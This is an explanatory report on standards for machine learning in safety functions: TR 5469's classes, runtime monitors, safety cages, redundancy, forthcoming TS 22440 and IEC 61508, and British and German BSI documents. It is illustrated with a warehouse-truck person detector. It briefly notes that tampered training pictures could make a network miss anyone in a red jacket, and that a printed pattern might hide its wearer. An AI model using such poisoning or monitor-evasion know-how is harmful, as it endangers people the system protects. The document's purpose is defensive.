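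Better provers would help with larger networks, but their proofs would still cover only small changes to the chosen images, and a person who crouches changes many pixels by a large amount. To prove that the network detects everybody, engineers would need the specification they lacked. A network that only calculates braking distance is a better candidate for proof, because a proof could compare it with the known formula over the whole range of inputs. Even then, a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993. That description may be inaccurate, for example if the floor is wetter than it assumes.

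### Asking less of the network

Designers can also lower the reliability the network needs, as the pilots do in Pai's example. Suppose the truck keeps its laser scanner as a second way to trigger the stop, and the scanner catches all but one in 1,000 of the people the network misses. The network could then be allowed to fail 5 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour instead of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the failure-free test would shrink from 6 million hours to 6,000, which ten trucks running around the clock could complete in 25 days.

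This saving depends on the two devices rarely missing the same person. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even separately developed versions of a program tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder for all of them. A camera and a laser have less in common than two programs reading the same data, but someone lying on the floor could be difficult for both to detect. To support the figure of one in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 independent cases in which the network misses a person, and the scanner would have to stop the truck in all of them. They can stage many of these cases with test figures instead of waiting for the network to fail in normal use.

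## What does the international guidance on AI and functional safety say?

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, is the main international document on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards offers an identical text for free. The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Most of its advice follows from a preference, stated in clause 10, for designs that stay safe when the AI fails over designs that rely only on improving the AI.

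### Usage levels and technology classes

Clause 6 contains a classification scheme with two axes. One axis, the usage level, describes how close the AI is to the safety function. The examples in the table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make automated decisions | A network triggers the truck's stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network reports brake wear to a technician |
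| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that makes automated decisions | An AI tool writes code for the brake controller |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automated decisions | An AI tool writes code for the brake-wear display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network slows the truck near people, so the laser scanner has to stop it less often |
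| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer reads pallet labels |

Deciding where one level ends and the next begins takes judgement. According to TR 5469, a diagnostic function assessed at level A2 can be assessed differently if the system's safety depends on the diagnosis, as it would if the brake-wear report were the only thing keeping a truck with bad brakes out of service.

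The technology class describes how well existing functional-safety standards cover the AI. Developers can build and review Class I technology with those standards alone. Class II technology also requires additional methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, the standards are not enough, even with all known additional methods.

One product can contain components from different classes. The software libraries that run the truck's network are Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. A learned model can also be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training. For example, a linear formula for braking distance that was fitted to data might qualify.

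The two axes together determine what TR 5469 has to offer:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus an "appropriate set of requirements" | No adequate methods known |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The table lists no methods for Class III because that class is for technologies with no known adequate methods. At level D, the AI cannot affect the safety function, whatever its class. Developers only have to show that the separation works, for example that a sandbox isolates the AI, and existing standards already cover this kind of evidence.

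A technology can move from Class III to Class II when someone finds suitable methods, and the table describes only what was known at publication. Clause 10.2.5 allows statistical evidence as part of the justification for both Class II and Class III technologies, but it does not explain how such evidence could justify a Class III component at levels A1 to C, where the table has no adequate methods.

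While TR 5469 was still a draft, Steimers and Bömer, of the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, criticised both axes in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. They objected that the usage levels ignore the actual risk of the whole system and that the classes ignore the features of the technology. A class depends only on fit with functional-safety standards, and TR 5469 was written because those standards did not address AI. Steimers and Bömer thought that the properties in clause 8, such as the complexity of the environment, could be a better basis. The published text calls these properties highly relevant to the classification but gives no rule for using them. The criticism about risk also still holds, because a network whose failure could kill someone can end up in the same cell as one whose failure could cause only a minor injury.

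### Classifying the truck twice

If the camera and network trigger the stop, the network is at level A1, because it makes an automated decision inside the safety function. Annex B assigns level A1 and Class II to a similar warehouse robot and to a car's camera network, which has to deal with pedestrians, so the truck's person detector would probably get the same result. Existing standards still cover the wiring, controller and brakes. The manufacturer has to show that the network fails dangerously no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. Testing alone would take about 6 million failure-free hours, so the manufacturer would need other evidence as well.

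If a conventional laser scanner triggers the stop and the network only steers, an assessor can judge the scanner and brakes by existing standards, and nobody has to prove that the network recognises people. The manufacturer must instead prove that the network cannot switch off the scanner, shrink the area it monitors or release the brakes. The scanner's range must also be long enough for the truck to stop at the highest speed and heaviest load the network can command. Engineers can check all this in days with design reviews and braking tests.

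The network in this second design is probably at level C, because steering affects how often the scanner has to act. TR 5469 gives a changed demand rate as its example of level C. A Class II network still needs additional requirements at level C, whereas it needs none at level D.

The demand rate can be important, for example in a chemical plant. The shutdown valve described earlier faces one demand in ten years and fails on one demand in 500, which gives one uncontrolled release in 5,000 years. If a new AI controller runs the plant closer to its limits and causes one demand a year, the release rate rises to one in 500 years with the same valve. The truck is less sensitive to this effect because its stop already works in high-demand mode, where the hourly failure rate of the scanner and brakes limits how often the stop can fail. But a network that steers close to blind corners can still cause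 accidents, because someone may step out within the truck's stopping distance.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) assigns level D to its AI, which predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread so that operators understand the situation better. An independent emergency shutdown with a conventional logic solver remains the safety function. Level D is plausible if the prediction cannot influence the shutdown at all. However, if operators ventilate a room earlier because of a prediction, or wait because the predicted spread looks harmless, they change how often the shutdown has to act, and level C would fit better.

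In the second design, the scanner stops the truck for pallets as well as people, so the manufacturer loses much of the benefit of a camera that can tell them apart.

### How developers derive acceptance criteria

Developers have to put together the "appropriate set of requirements" for Class II for each product, as there is no ready-made list. TR 5469 offers a procedure for this called the three-stage realization principle. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human experts (which includes training), and processing new inputs to produce outputs. They are meant to make developers examine the data as well as the software, and are not a life cycle.

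For each stage, developers choose desirable properties, such as robustness. They divide each property into topics, look for methods that address each topic, and derive acceptance criteria from those methods. The criteria then go into an overall argument, such as an assurance case, that the remaining risk is acceptable under a general principle. One is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, is that a new system should be at least as good overall as the system it replaces.

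For the truck, one property might be robustness at the output stage, and one topic might be low sun at the loading dock. A suitable method would be to drive the truck at test figures at different times of day and count how often the network misses one. The manufacturer might propose a criterion of at most one miss in 10,000 encounters. If ten people an hour cross the truck's path at the dock, this permits one miss every 1,000 hours, which is 2,000 times the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The criterion is therefore too weak unless something else stops the truck. TR 5469 asks developers to connect the criterion to tolerable risk but does not give a worked example.

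The warehouse example in Annex B leaves most of the analysis undone. It lists six properties and 12 combinations of property and stage, but analyses only one combination, which is how to verify the network's outputs. According to the annex, developers should define a correct output, decide which inputs to test, relate the results to existing sensor standards and fix in advance when testing may stop. They should also measure performance for pixels, images, sequences and the whole dataset. The annex gives no numbers for any of these steps. It then states that the same analysis applies to the other 11 combinations and concludes that the network is Class II. The car example also analyses only one of 12 combinations.

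This makes the difference between Class II and Class III hard to check. TR 5469 sets no minimum for how well the additional methods must work, so two competent assessors could disagree about which class the same network belongs in. A manufacturer has a strong reason to choose Class II, because Class III rules out the product in its current form.

The advice on data is more concrete. Clause 9.3 starts from the hazard analysis and raises four points:

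- whether the data include every safety-relevant scenario
- whether the test data cover all reasonable variations of each dangerous situation
- whether there are enough varied test data for each situation
- whether the results stay stable when the input changes in ways that should not matter.

Annex C grades the effort as low, middle or high. At the middle level, for example, developers should in principle cover every pair of relevant attribute values. Suppose they describe each encounter by lighting, clothing, posture, distance and background, with four options for each. There are 1,024 possible combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones contain every pair. However, these 16 can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a crouching person in dark clothes in low sun. For high-level requirements, developers may therefore have to cover sets of three or more. The annex does not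 match the grades to SILs.

### Runtime monitors and backups

A runtime monitor is a separate, usually simpler function that checks a learned component in use and overrides it or triggers a safe state. Clause 10.2.2 describes a monitor that detects signs that the AI may be wrong and switches to a backup. The backup may be another controller or a power cut, which is enough for a truck on a level floor.

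The monitor can watch the network's inputs, its outputs or its internal state.

An input monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data. If the network was trained only on daytime pictures, the monitor should react when it gets dark. Simple limits, such as a minimum brightness, are unlikely to reveal most gaps in the training data, because an image has too many dimensions. Tiny changes to an image can also cause a network to make errors without making the image look unusual.

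An output monitor compares the network's result with a known boundary or with another model. This works well if the network commands a speed, because engineers know which speeds are too high. It works badly for detecting people, because the network produces the same output when it misses someone as it does for an empty aisle. The monitor therefore needs another source of information, such as a second sensor.

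The third kind of monitor uses the network's own signs of uncertainty. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently by giving wrong answers with high confidence. Developers must therefore calibrate the confidence values against real results, but the values may still be misleading for unfamiliar inputs.

A monitor can also react too late. TR 5469 points out that when the monitor intervenes, the system must still be able to reach a safe state despite its inertia. If the truck travels at 1.5 metres a second and its monitor waits for five unusual images in a row, the truck covers 0.75 metres before it starts to brake. Reacting to every unusual image avoids this delay but causes false alarms. At 36,000 images an hour, a false alarm on one image in 10,000 would stop the truck three or four times an hour, and the warehouse staff might soon try to disable the monitor.

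Developers may also use AI for the monitor. They then have to justify its independence from the network it checks, since two networks trained on the same pictures may have the same gaps.

A person can also act as the supervisor, but TR 5469 warns that this may not reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, an autonomous car is driving slowly and carefully because of black ice. The driver, unaware of the ice, does not understand why the car is so slow and takes over.

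### Keeping the AI within limits

Another option is a safety cage, in which a conventional function works out which actions are safe and restricts the AI to those. The AI can optimise within the cage, and the safety argument covers only the cage.

For moving equipment, a fixed limit on commands is usually not enough, because the equipment does not respond instantly. TR 5469 suggests barrier functions, which define the safe region by the state of the system. A simple one for the truck, ignoring reaction time, is:

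h = d − v² / (2a)

Here d is the free distance ahead, v is the truck's speed and a is its braking deceleration. The truck can stop in time as long as h is not negative, so a conventional controller brakes before h falls below zero. With 2 m free and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the truck may travel at up to 2 m/s.

The cage depends on accurate assumptions and measurements. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the truck needs four metres to stop from that speed instead of two. The formula also needs a trustworthy value for d, so the cage offers little protection if the distance comes from the same network that drives the truck.

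Engineers can widen the safety margin, but limits that are too strict make the AI pointless. TR 5469 notes that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it imitates the limiter. For example, a truck that must crawl whenever anything is within ten metres will behave much the same with or without the learned component.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi. The architecture is meant to let industrial robots, which mostly follow fixed programs, use AI-based controllers safely.

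### Redundancy and diversity

Developers can also run several networks and combine their results. In the simplest version for the truck, two networks examine each scene and the truck stops if either detects a person. Suppose each network misses one person in 1,000. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss one person in a million. But if the second network also misses 5% of the people the first one misses, the pair misses one in 20,000, which is 50 times as many.

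TR 5469 therefore recommends combining redundancy with diversity. Different teams can develop the networks with different training data, labelling rules and sensors, or define the task differently, so that one network detects people and the other measures distance. It is hard to show that such differences help, because there are many measures of diversity and TR 5469 leaves open whether they are suitable for choosing which networks to combine.

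A safety argument based on redundancy needs evidence that the networks do not fail together. TR 5469 suggests verification and simulation to provide this evidence, including a demonstration that common-cause failures are absent. That is hard to demonstrate in simulation because a simulator without reflective floors, for example, cannot reveal that both networks mistake a person's legs for reflections.

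Clause 10.3 adds ways to improve the network itself, though none of them replaces a safe architecture. Developers can train the network on deliberately disturbed images, but this mainly helps against the kinds of disturbance they thought of. They can remove unimportant parts of the network to simplify it, but this may reduce its performance. Attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a result, help developers find errors but give an incomplete explanation.

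### What TR 5469 leaves out

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It also gives no thresholds for miss rate, training set size or the share of errors a monitor must catch. Under Clause 11, using AI does not change the level of safety a system needs, but the classification scheme does not include SIL, so it does not give stricter measures for a SIL 3 truck than for a SIL 1 truck. A manufacturer can use the document as a checklist of questions and possible methods, but must still persuade an assessor that the answers are good enough.

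The report also covers only protective functions. It offers no method for AI that engineers use to make equipment inherently safer (such as a program that plans separate routes for trucks and people) or for AI that produces safety information for users.

The clearest restriction is that footnotes to the classification table allow only offline learning, during development, at levels A1 to C. Learning in operation is possible only at level D, because a system that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. The truck's person detector therefore must not adapt itself to each warehouse. The manufacturer can still collect new pictures, retrain the network offline and test the new version before installing it.

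Even this restriction is less firm than it looks. For levels A to C, Clause 8.2 recommends only very careful consideration before using a system that changes its own behaviour. A manufacturer can also ignore the footnotes without violating any requirement.

### The successor: ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are now writing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can contain requirements. They first planned a single document, but on 6 May 2024 they closed that project and registered three parts. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2, a joint working group is drafting the series, with AI experts from SC 42 and functional-safety experts from SC 65A.

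| Part | Content | Last recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Project registered, 6 May 2024 |
| 2 | Guidance | Project registered, 6 May 2024 |
| 3 | Examples of application | Committee draft; comment period closed in April 2026 |

The IEC catalogue lists the closing date for Part 3 as 10 April, and the ISO/IEC catalogue lists it as 11 April. The ISO/IEC records for Parts 1 and 2 list no stage after registration, but Part 3 has advanced since then, so the other two parts probably have too. In October 2026, the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as a committee draft under development and said that no standard on the subject existed.

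Part 1 would contain the mandatory material. The scope published by ISO/IEC includes requirements on terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. These requirements would apply to the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, and manufacturers would have to use them together with existing functional-safety standards. The truck's manufacturer would follow TS 22440 for the network in addition to the standards for the rest of the truck.

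The public descriptions do not show how strict the individual requirements would be. "Requirements on architectures" could mean that every network at level A1 needs an independent monitor, or only that the manufacturer must document why it chose its design. It is also unclear whether Part 1 will set numerical limits. If it contains only process requirements, two manufacturers could conform and still accept very different miss rates.

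### AI in the next edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 will cover AI, though mostly by referring to other documents. When Steimers and Bömer wrote about the draft of TR 5469, the revision was not due to cover AI. IEC released a committee draft of the new edition around the start of October 2022, according to Ladkin's post to a system safety mailing list, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022). By February 2025, an IEC draft of Part 4 defined "software technology classes" for AI.

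The clearest statement is in the draft scope of Part 1, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The standard applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440, but not to Class III software. According to a note, engineers can apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. Buyers could misunderstand this, because a truck's computer might meet SIL 2 while the network running on it meets no SIL.

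The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, which covers software, is less helpful. It mentions all three classes, but the sentence is garbled, so it is unclear whether Classes II and III are included.

IEC (2026) describes the change in Part 1 as a clarification of the scope, with references to external guidance. It also lists a separate annex on "data driven systems" among the changes to Part 3. The 2010 edition uses this term for conventional software that engineers adapt by entering data, such as a signalling program configured for a particular railway station, so it probably does not refer to machine learning.

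Voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. TS 22440 may take longer, since its Part 3 was still a committee draft in April 2026. If the new edition comes out first, it will refer manufacturers of Class II systems to requirements that ISO and IEC have not yet published.

Other standards will also need time to adapt. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes the standards for railways, process plants and machinery that derive from IEC 61508 as equally rigid about AI. Like Analog Devices, the paper interprets the entry on fault correction as covering AI in general. A new edition of IEC 61508 does not automatically change the standards based on it, and each committee must decide whether and when to adopt the new classes. Until then, the truck's manufacturer can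 certify the design with the laser scanner under existing standards, but the design that relies on the network still needs its own case.

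## What have the British and German bodies called BSI produced?

Two unrelated organisations with the initials BSI publish documents on AI. The British Standards Institution (BSI) publishes standards and, along with other companies in its group, sells certification, testing and training, according to ISHN's *BSI Makes PAS 1881:2026 Update Draft Available for Public Consultation* (2025). Germany's cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (also BSI), says in an overview of its AI work that it does basic research and develops requirements, test criteria and test methods.

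Security and safety overlap where an attack could cause an accident. Someone who tampered with the warehouse truck's training pictures could train its network to fail to detect anyone in a red jacket. But most of the German documents help an auditor judge whether an AI system is trustworthy in general, while the British ones that deal with safety each cover a single industry.

### What BSI writes and what it adopts

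The British BSI's AI committee, ART/1, mirrors SC 42 and JTC 21 (the international and European AI committees) and produces an independent national portfolio, according to *ART/1*, a page on BSI's standards-development site. Mirroring means that British experts comment on the other committees' drafts and decide how Britain votes. In June 2026, ART/1 had 110 items in progress and 45 published.

Most of this is probably not BSI's own writing. The first part of a document's reference usually shows where the text came from:

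| Reference | Origin of the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BS ISO/IEC or PD ISO/IEC | International, adopted by BSI | PD ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, on functional safety and AI |
| BS EN or PD CEN/CLC | European, adopted by BSI | PD CEN/CLC TR 18145:2025, on the environmental sustainability of AI |
| BS and a number | BSI | BS 30440:2023, on healthcare AI |
| BS/AAMI | BSI and an American partner | BS/AAMI 34971:2023, on machine learning in medical devices |
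| PAS | BSI, for a sponsor | PAS 1881:2026, on trials of automated vehicles |

The first ten published documents on ART/1's list are all ISO/IEC technical specifications or technical reports. Of the first ten in progress, eight are ISO/IEC documents, one is a proposal to adopt an ISO/IEC standard on formal methods for neural networks, and one is a 2023 proposal on AI system logging.

A buyer who sees "BSI" on the cover therefore can't assume that British experts wrote the document or that it contains requirements. The British edition of TR 5469, for example, contains no requirements.

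### BS 30440: validating AI in healthcare

BS 30440 began at Guy's and St Thomas' Cancer Centre in London, which reviewed the published frameworks for evaluating healthcare AI. According to BSI's *Champion safety and ethics*, the review found no nationally or internationally agreed validation framework. BSI then convened a panel from industry, government and healthcare to write one. Haider Husain, who worked on the standard, described the market to the charity Future Care Capital as "a bit of a wild west". BSI published the 34-page standard, *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare*, on 25 July 2023.

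The framework described in *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, 2023) follows a product through five phases: inception, development, validation, deployment and monitoring. The phases contain 18 assessment criteria in total, each made up of clauses that an auditor can check. Developers may work through the phases in a different order, but they must address every criterion.

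The criteria cover much more than safety. A product must offer a demonstrable clinical benefit, perform well enough, fit safely into clinical work and produce fair outcomes for different groups of patients. There are also criteria on carbon impact, which the public consultation strongly supported. All five phases cover human factors, meaning how people use and misunderstand the product.

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for fractures in X-rays. It would compare its development process with each criterion, plan how to close the gaps, and then collect evidence as it built the product, ideally with an internal auditor working beside the developers. A competent external auditor would then evaluate the evidence. BSI describes the result as "absolute conformity", so high accuracy presumably cannot make up for a missing fairness assessment. A hospital can require the certificate before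 buying the program, just as many buyers ask for ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard.

The standard is most useful for products that medical-device law does not cover, such as a program that forecasts how many beds a hospital will need. For devices the law does cover, it overlaps with the regulations and with the NHS's clinical safety standards, DCB 0129 and DCB 0160. Sujan and colleagues say that the same evidence should help a developer get regulatory approval, but the standard does not replace the law.

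The standard also assumes that the supplier knows how the model was designed, which a company that builds its product on somebody else's large language model may not. Sujan and colleagues say that such a supplier would not be compliant unless it could design an "assurance wrapper" around the model, which the standard does not yet address.

BS 30440 goes further than TR 5469 because it is a specification with an external audit. However, it assesses products as a whole and does not work like a functional-safety standard. Neither BSI nor Sujan and colleagues describe a step that derives a maximum rate of dangerous failures from a hazard. A single limit would also be hard to set because the standard covers both fracture detection and bed planning.

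### PAS 1881: trials of automated vehicles

A British PAS resembles the ISO/IEC document of the same name, but an outside sponsor commissions it. The Safety Critical Systems Club, an association for safety engineers, calls it a "sponsored, fast-track, consensus-building informal standard". The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a UK government unit, sponsors PAS 1881 and worked with the Department for Transport on the latest edition.

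The document tells organisations that test automated vehicles what to put in their safety case. Fowler (2020), in *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing*, set out the first edition, which requires the following among other things:

| Part of the safety case | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| Vehicle and driving system | Changes to the base vehicle, sensors, software versions and known limitations |
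| Operational design domain | The conditions in which the system is designed to work, how it checks that it is within them, and evidence that it is safe there |
| Operational risk assessment | Risks to the safety operator, passengers, other road users, road workers and third parties, and the controls for each |
| Route | For public roads, an assessment showing that the route suits the vehicle and the test |
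| Operation and control | How the operator learns that action is needed, and evidence that a safety driver has time to respond |
| Security | An assessment of cyber, physical and personnel security |
| System safety | An overview of the functional-safety and other technical assessments, including who did them and how independent they were |
| Emergency response | A plan developed with the emergency services |

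The case has to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the organisation has taken every measure unless the time, money and effort it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The trial's organisers also have to keep the case up to date, for example after a near miss or a software update.

The first edition of PAS 1881 has one requirement specifically on learned components. If a vehicle uses AI, the safety case must demonstrate that its decisions are "reliable and safe" and that the training data represent the operational design domain. The requirement sets no threshold, so if a shuttle will run after dark for a third of its hours but only 5% of its training images show darkness, one assessor could accept the data and another could reject them. PAS 1881 also leaves the vehicle's technical safety to other standards, so a trial's safety case depends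 on results from assessments that PAS 1881 does not specify.

A trial can still be acceptably safe because somebody supervises the vehicle, but only if that person can react in time. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 27 metres in two seconds, so a safety driver who needs two seconds to notice a mistake and brake cannot prevent a collision with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. The requirement for evidence on response time therefore matters more than the presence of a driver. Fowler also requires the safety case to explain how the organisation deals with complacency, distraction and fatigue, which are likely when a vehicle drives well for hours.

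BSI first revised the document fully in 2022, in *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicles*. BSI published the current edition on 16 March 2026, after a consultation that closed on 3 December 2025. It has 58 pages, and anyone can download it for free. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026) lists the main changes:

- requirements for assessing the route, to inform the risk assessment
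- more requirements on documenting changes to the base vehicle
- more requirements on how organisations review and approve safety cases
- more requirements on safety management systems
- a method for deciding which incidents and near misses to deal with first
- requirements for the controls that override the automated driving system
- more requirements on insurance.

The requirements on override controls strengthen the weakest point of the supervised trial. If software can delay or block the driver's brake pedal, an alert driver is little help. Engineers can assess the pedal and its wiring with conventional methods, as they can the truck's laser scanner. None of the listed changes is specifically about machine learning.

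The new edition is also narrower. The first covered remote operators and required them to be at least as safe as an alert driver in the vehicle. The 2026 edition applies only if a safety driver or operator inside the vehicle monitors it continuously and can intervene immediately. It therefore excludes empty vehicles, although they depend most on the learned component. It would exclude the warehouse truck for the same reason.

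Compliance does not oblige a road authority to accept the safety case, and the first edition states that it "is not to be regarded as a British Standard".

### BS/AAMI 34971: machine learning in medical devices

BSI and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards organisation, published *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* in 2023. The guide helps manufacturers apply ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, to devices that use machine learning. It is a British Standard but contains no requirements of its own. A medical-device subcommittee, not ART/1, handled BSI's part of the work.

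ISO 14971 already requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate risks and control them. The guide adds hazards that they might overlook with a learned component, from poor data management to bias. It cites an image classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies, which learned to detect snow because many of the wolf pictures had it in the background. A medical equivalent would be a program that recognises the scanner used for the sickest patients instead of the disease.

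The guide leaves the risk-management process as it was. BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023) says the guide's developers hoped it would become the basis of international guidance. The guide is useful as a list of things that can go wrong, but a manufacturer still has to decide how much evidence is enough to show that they won't.

### Is there a British Standard for AI in safety functions?

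No British Standard that sets requirements for AI inside a safety function across all industries appears in three places where one would expect it:

- the first ten published and first ten unfinished items on ART/1's list
- BSI's *Practical progress with AI* (2025), an overview of its AI work
- the catalogue page AI Standards Hub's *BSI British Standards Institution*, from a project that BSI runs with the Alan Turing Institute and the National Physical Laboratory.

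This is good evidence but not proof, because ART/1 has another 100 items in progress and other BSI committees also write about AI. The closest entry is TS 22440, the planned international specification on functional safety and AI. In June 2026, ART/1 still listed it as a proposal with no start date, and BSI would be adopting it rather than writing its own.

A purely British standard might not help the truck's manufacturer much. IEC 61508 is international, and a company that sells the same truck in Britain and Germany would not want to prove its network safe in two different ways.

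### A5 and the German audit catalogues

The German Federal Office set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence in 2019 because standards for conventional IT do not transfer directly to modern AI, which leaves auditors without suitable criteria, methods and tools. An early result was AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for auditing cloud-based AI services. The security consultancy usd reports in *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025) that the office later published criteria for the financial sector and for federal government, but neither set covers machinery.

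The newest and broadest project is the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5. usd's *A5* (2026) reports that the office published a draft in German in July 2026 and invited comments until 31 August. The draft is for everyone along the supply chain, including companies that develop, provide and operate AI systems. Its first criteria form a baseline module that applies to any technology and any use.

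The audit method follows C5, the office's established catalogue for cloud security, and builds on ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditing claims other than financial statements. The auditor gathers evidence on whether an organisation meets stated criteria and then reports a conclusion.

In an invented example, one criterion might require the truck's supplier to test its network for robustness before every release. The auditor could check the records of the last 12 releases to confirm that the supplier ran the test each time and that somebody followed up the failures. This check would be useful because a supplier that skips its own tests is unlikely to have a safe product. It would not show whether missing one person in 10,000 is acceptable, which depends on the truck's speed, its brakes and the people around it. A module that applies equally to a truck and a chatbot cannot contain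 such a limit, but a later module for machinery could.

The office's earlier *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* similarly warns that an audit report does not by itself show that a service's robustness, reliability or data quality is appropriate for a particular use. Customers have to make that judgement themselves and bear any remaining risk.

### QUAIDAL: measuring training data

QUAIDAL is the German Federal Office's catalogue for the quality of training data. The EU's AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant and representative, among other things, and the catalogue is meant to help developers measure such qualities. The regional technology association Silicon Saxony (2025) describes the catalogue's levels as building blocks, measures, and metrics and methods. According to heise online's *Data quality*, it has ten quality criteria, such as representativeness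 and diversity, and 143 metrics and methods. The office published the first version in mid-2025, partly in machine-readable form, and asked for comments.

For the truck, one useful metric would compare how often a situation appears in the training pictures with how often it occurs in the warehouse. If workers are crouching in 2% of encounters, but only 200 of the 100,000 training pictures (0.2%) show somebody crouching, then crouching people are under-represented tenfold and the developers know to collect more pictures of them.

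Matching the warehouse exactly can also be wrong. If somebody lies on the floor in one encounter in 100,000, a representative set of 100,000 pictures would contain about one example of the most dangerous case, and developers need many more. The catalogue allows for this problem, and heise online mentions deliberate weighting of subgroups and enough coverage of rare combinations. But covering rare cases conflicts with matching the warehouse, so somebody has to decide case by case which matters more.

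These metrics also depend on what the developers chose to label. If nobody recorded posture, the metrics cannot be used to detect that crouching people are missing from the data. Even excellent data do not guarantee that the network has learned the right thing from them. QUAIDAL can therefore support only the part of a safety case that concerns data. TR 5469 discusses data too, but does not provide a comparable set of metrics.

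### What can an auditor check?

The German Federal Office has also studied how far AI can be audited, through a series of workshops it runs with the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI). *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) presents the most detailed result, a proposed "Certification Readiness Matrix". Its rows are the phases of a system's life, along with the organisation and surroundings in which the system works, and its columns are seven technical aspects. Each cell gets a score from 0 (not auditable) to 10 (fully auditable).

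The following table applies the seven aspects to the truck. The questions are invented, and the last column summarises the overall assessment by Berghoff and colleagues.

| Aspect | A question about the truck | State of auditing in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Which pictures trained the version now in use? | Among the most advanced |
| Risk management | Who decided that the remaining risk is acceptable, and why? | Among the most advanced |
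| Performance | How many people does the network miss on the test set? | Partly advanced |
| Security | Can a printed pattern on a jacket hide its wearer? | Most work still open |
| Safety | Does the system protect people from physical harm? | Most work still open |
| Robustness | Does the network cope with natural changes it never saw in training? | Most work still open |
| Interpretability | Why did it miss this person? | Most work still open |

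Auditors can already answer the first two questions largely with documents and interviews, as they would for conventional software. The third needs a test set and a way of counting errors. Robustness is much harder to assess, because its definition includes situations that the training did not cover. A tester can try fog, glare and a dirty lens, but has no complete list of possible situations and so cannot say what share of them the tests have covered. An auditor of the truck could therefore establish with some confidence how its makers worked, but with much less confidence how the network will behave at the customer's site.

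The scores are weak evidence. Berghoff and colleagues say they based the scores on experience and intuition, and they warn against reading too much into them. They scored the examples from ten workshop talks separately and kept the highest score for each cell. If auditors could check robustness well for one simple system and badly for the other nine, the matrix would show the good result. It therefore describes what is possible in principle, and probably overstates how well auditors can check a typical product.

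One of the talks shows both the promise and the limits of simpler networks. Researchers from Vienna and MIT built a lane-keeping system for cars, using a design inspired by the nervous system of a roundworm with 302 neurons. The part that decides whether to steer left or right has so few artificial neurons that people can follow how it works. But it relies on a conventional image network, which reduces each camera picture to 32 values. The warehouse truck would likewise still need a network that nobody can follow to find the person in the picture, which is harder than deciding to brake.

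Berghoff and colleagues thought that breakthroughs allowing full auditability were unlikely in the near future. A year later, the German Federal Office's 2023 conference slides still described the methods and tools for auditing AI as missing or not practical enough. The slides also added a third dimension to the matrix for the conditions of each use. This is sensible because a score for "robustness" means little without knowing whether the network will be used in a bright warehouse or on a wet road at night.

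Software that explains a network's decisions has not closed the gap. The German Federal Office's overview summarises the office's 2025 paper on methods that calculate an explanation after the network has made its decision. The office considers these methods useful for research and for improving models, but questions whether they can be used securely and reliably in assessments. An auditor can learn something about one picture from a highlighted outline around a detected worker, but very little about how the network will handle the next picture.

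### How mature are these documents?

BS 30440 comes closest to the checkable requirements of a mature standard, because its clauses are written for auditors. Most of PAS 1881 is also checkable in a limited sense, since anyone can see whether a safety case contains a route assessment or an emergency plan. Checking whether the training data are representative is harder. QUAIDAL's metrics could help with this, but a metric needs a limit before it can serve as a requirement.

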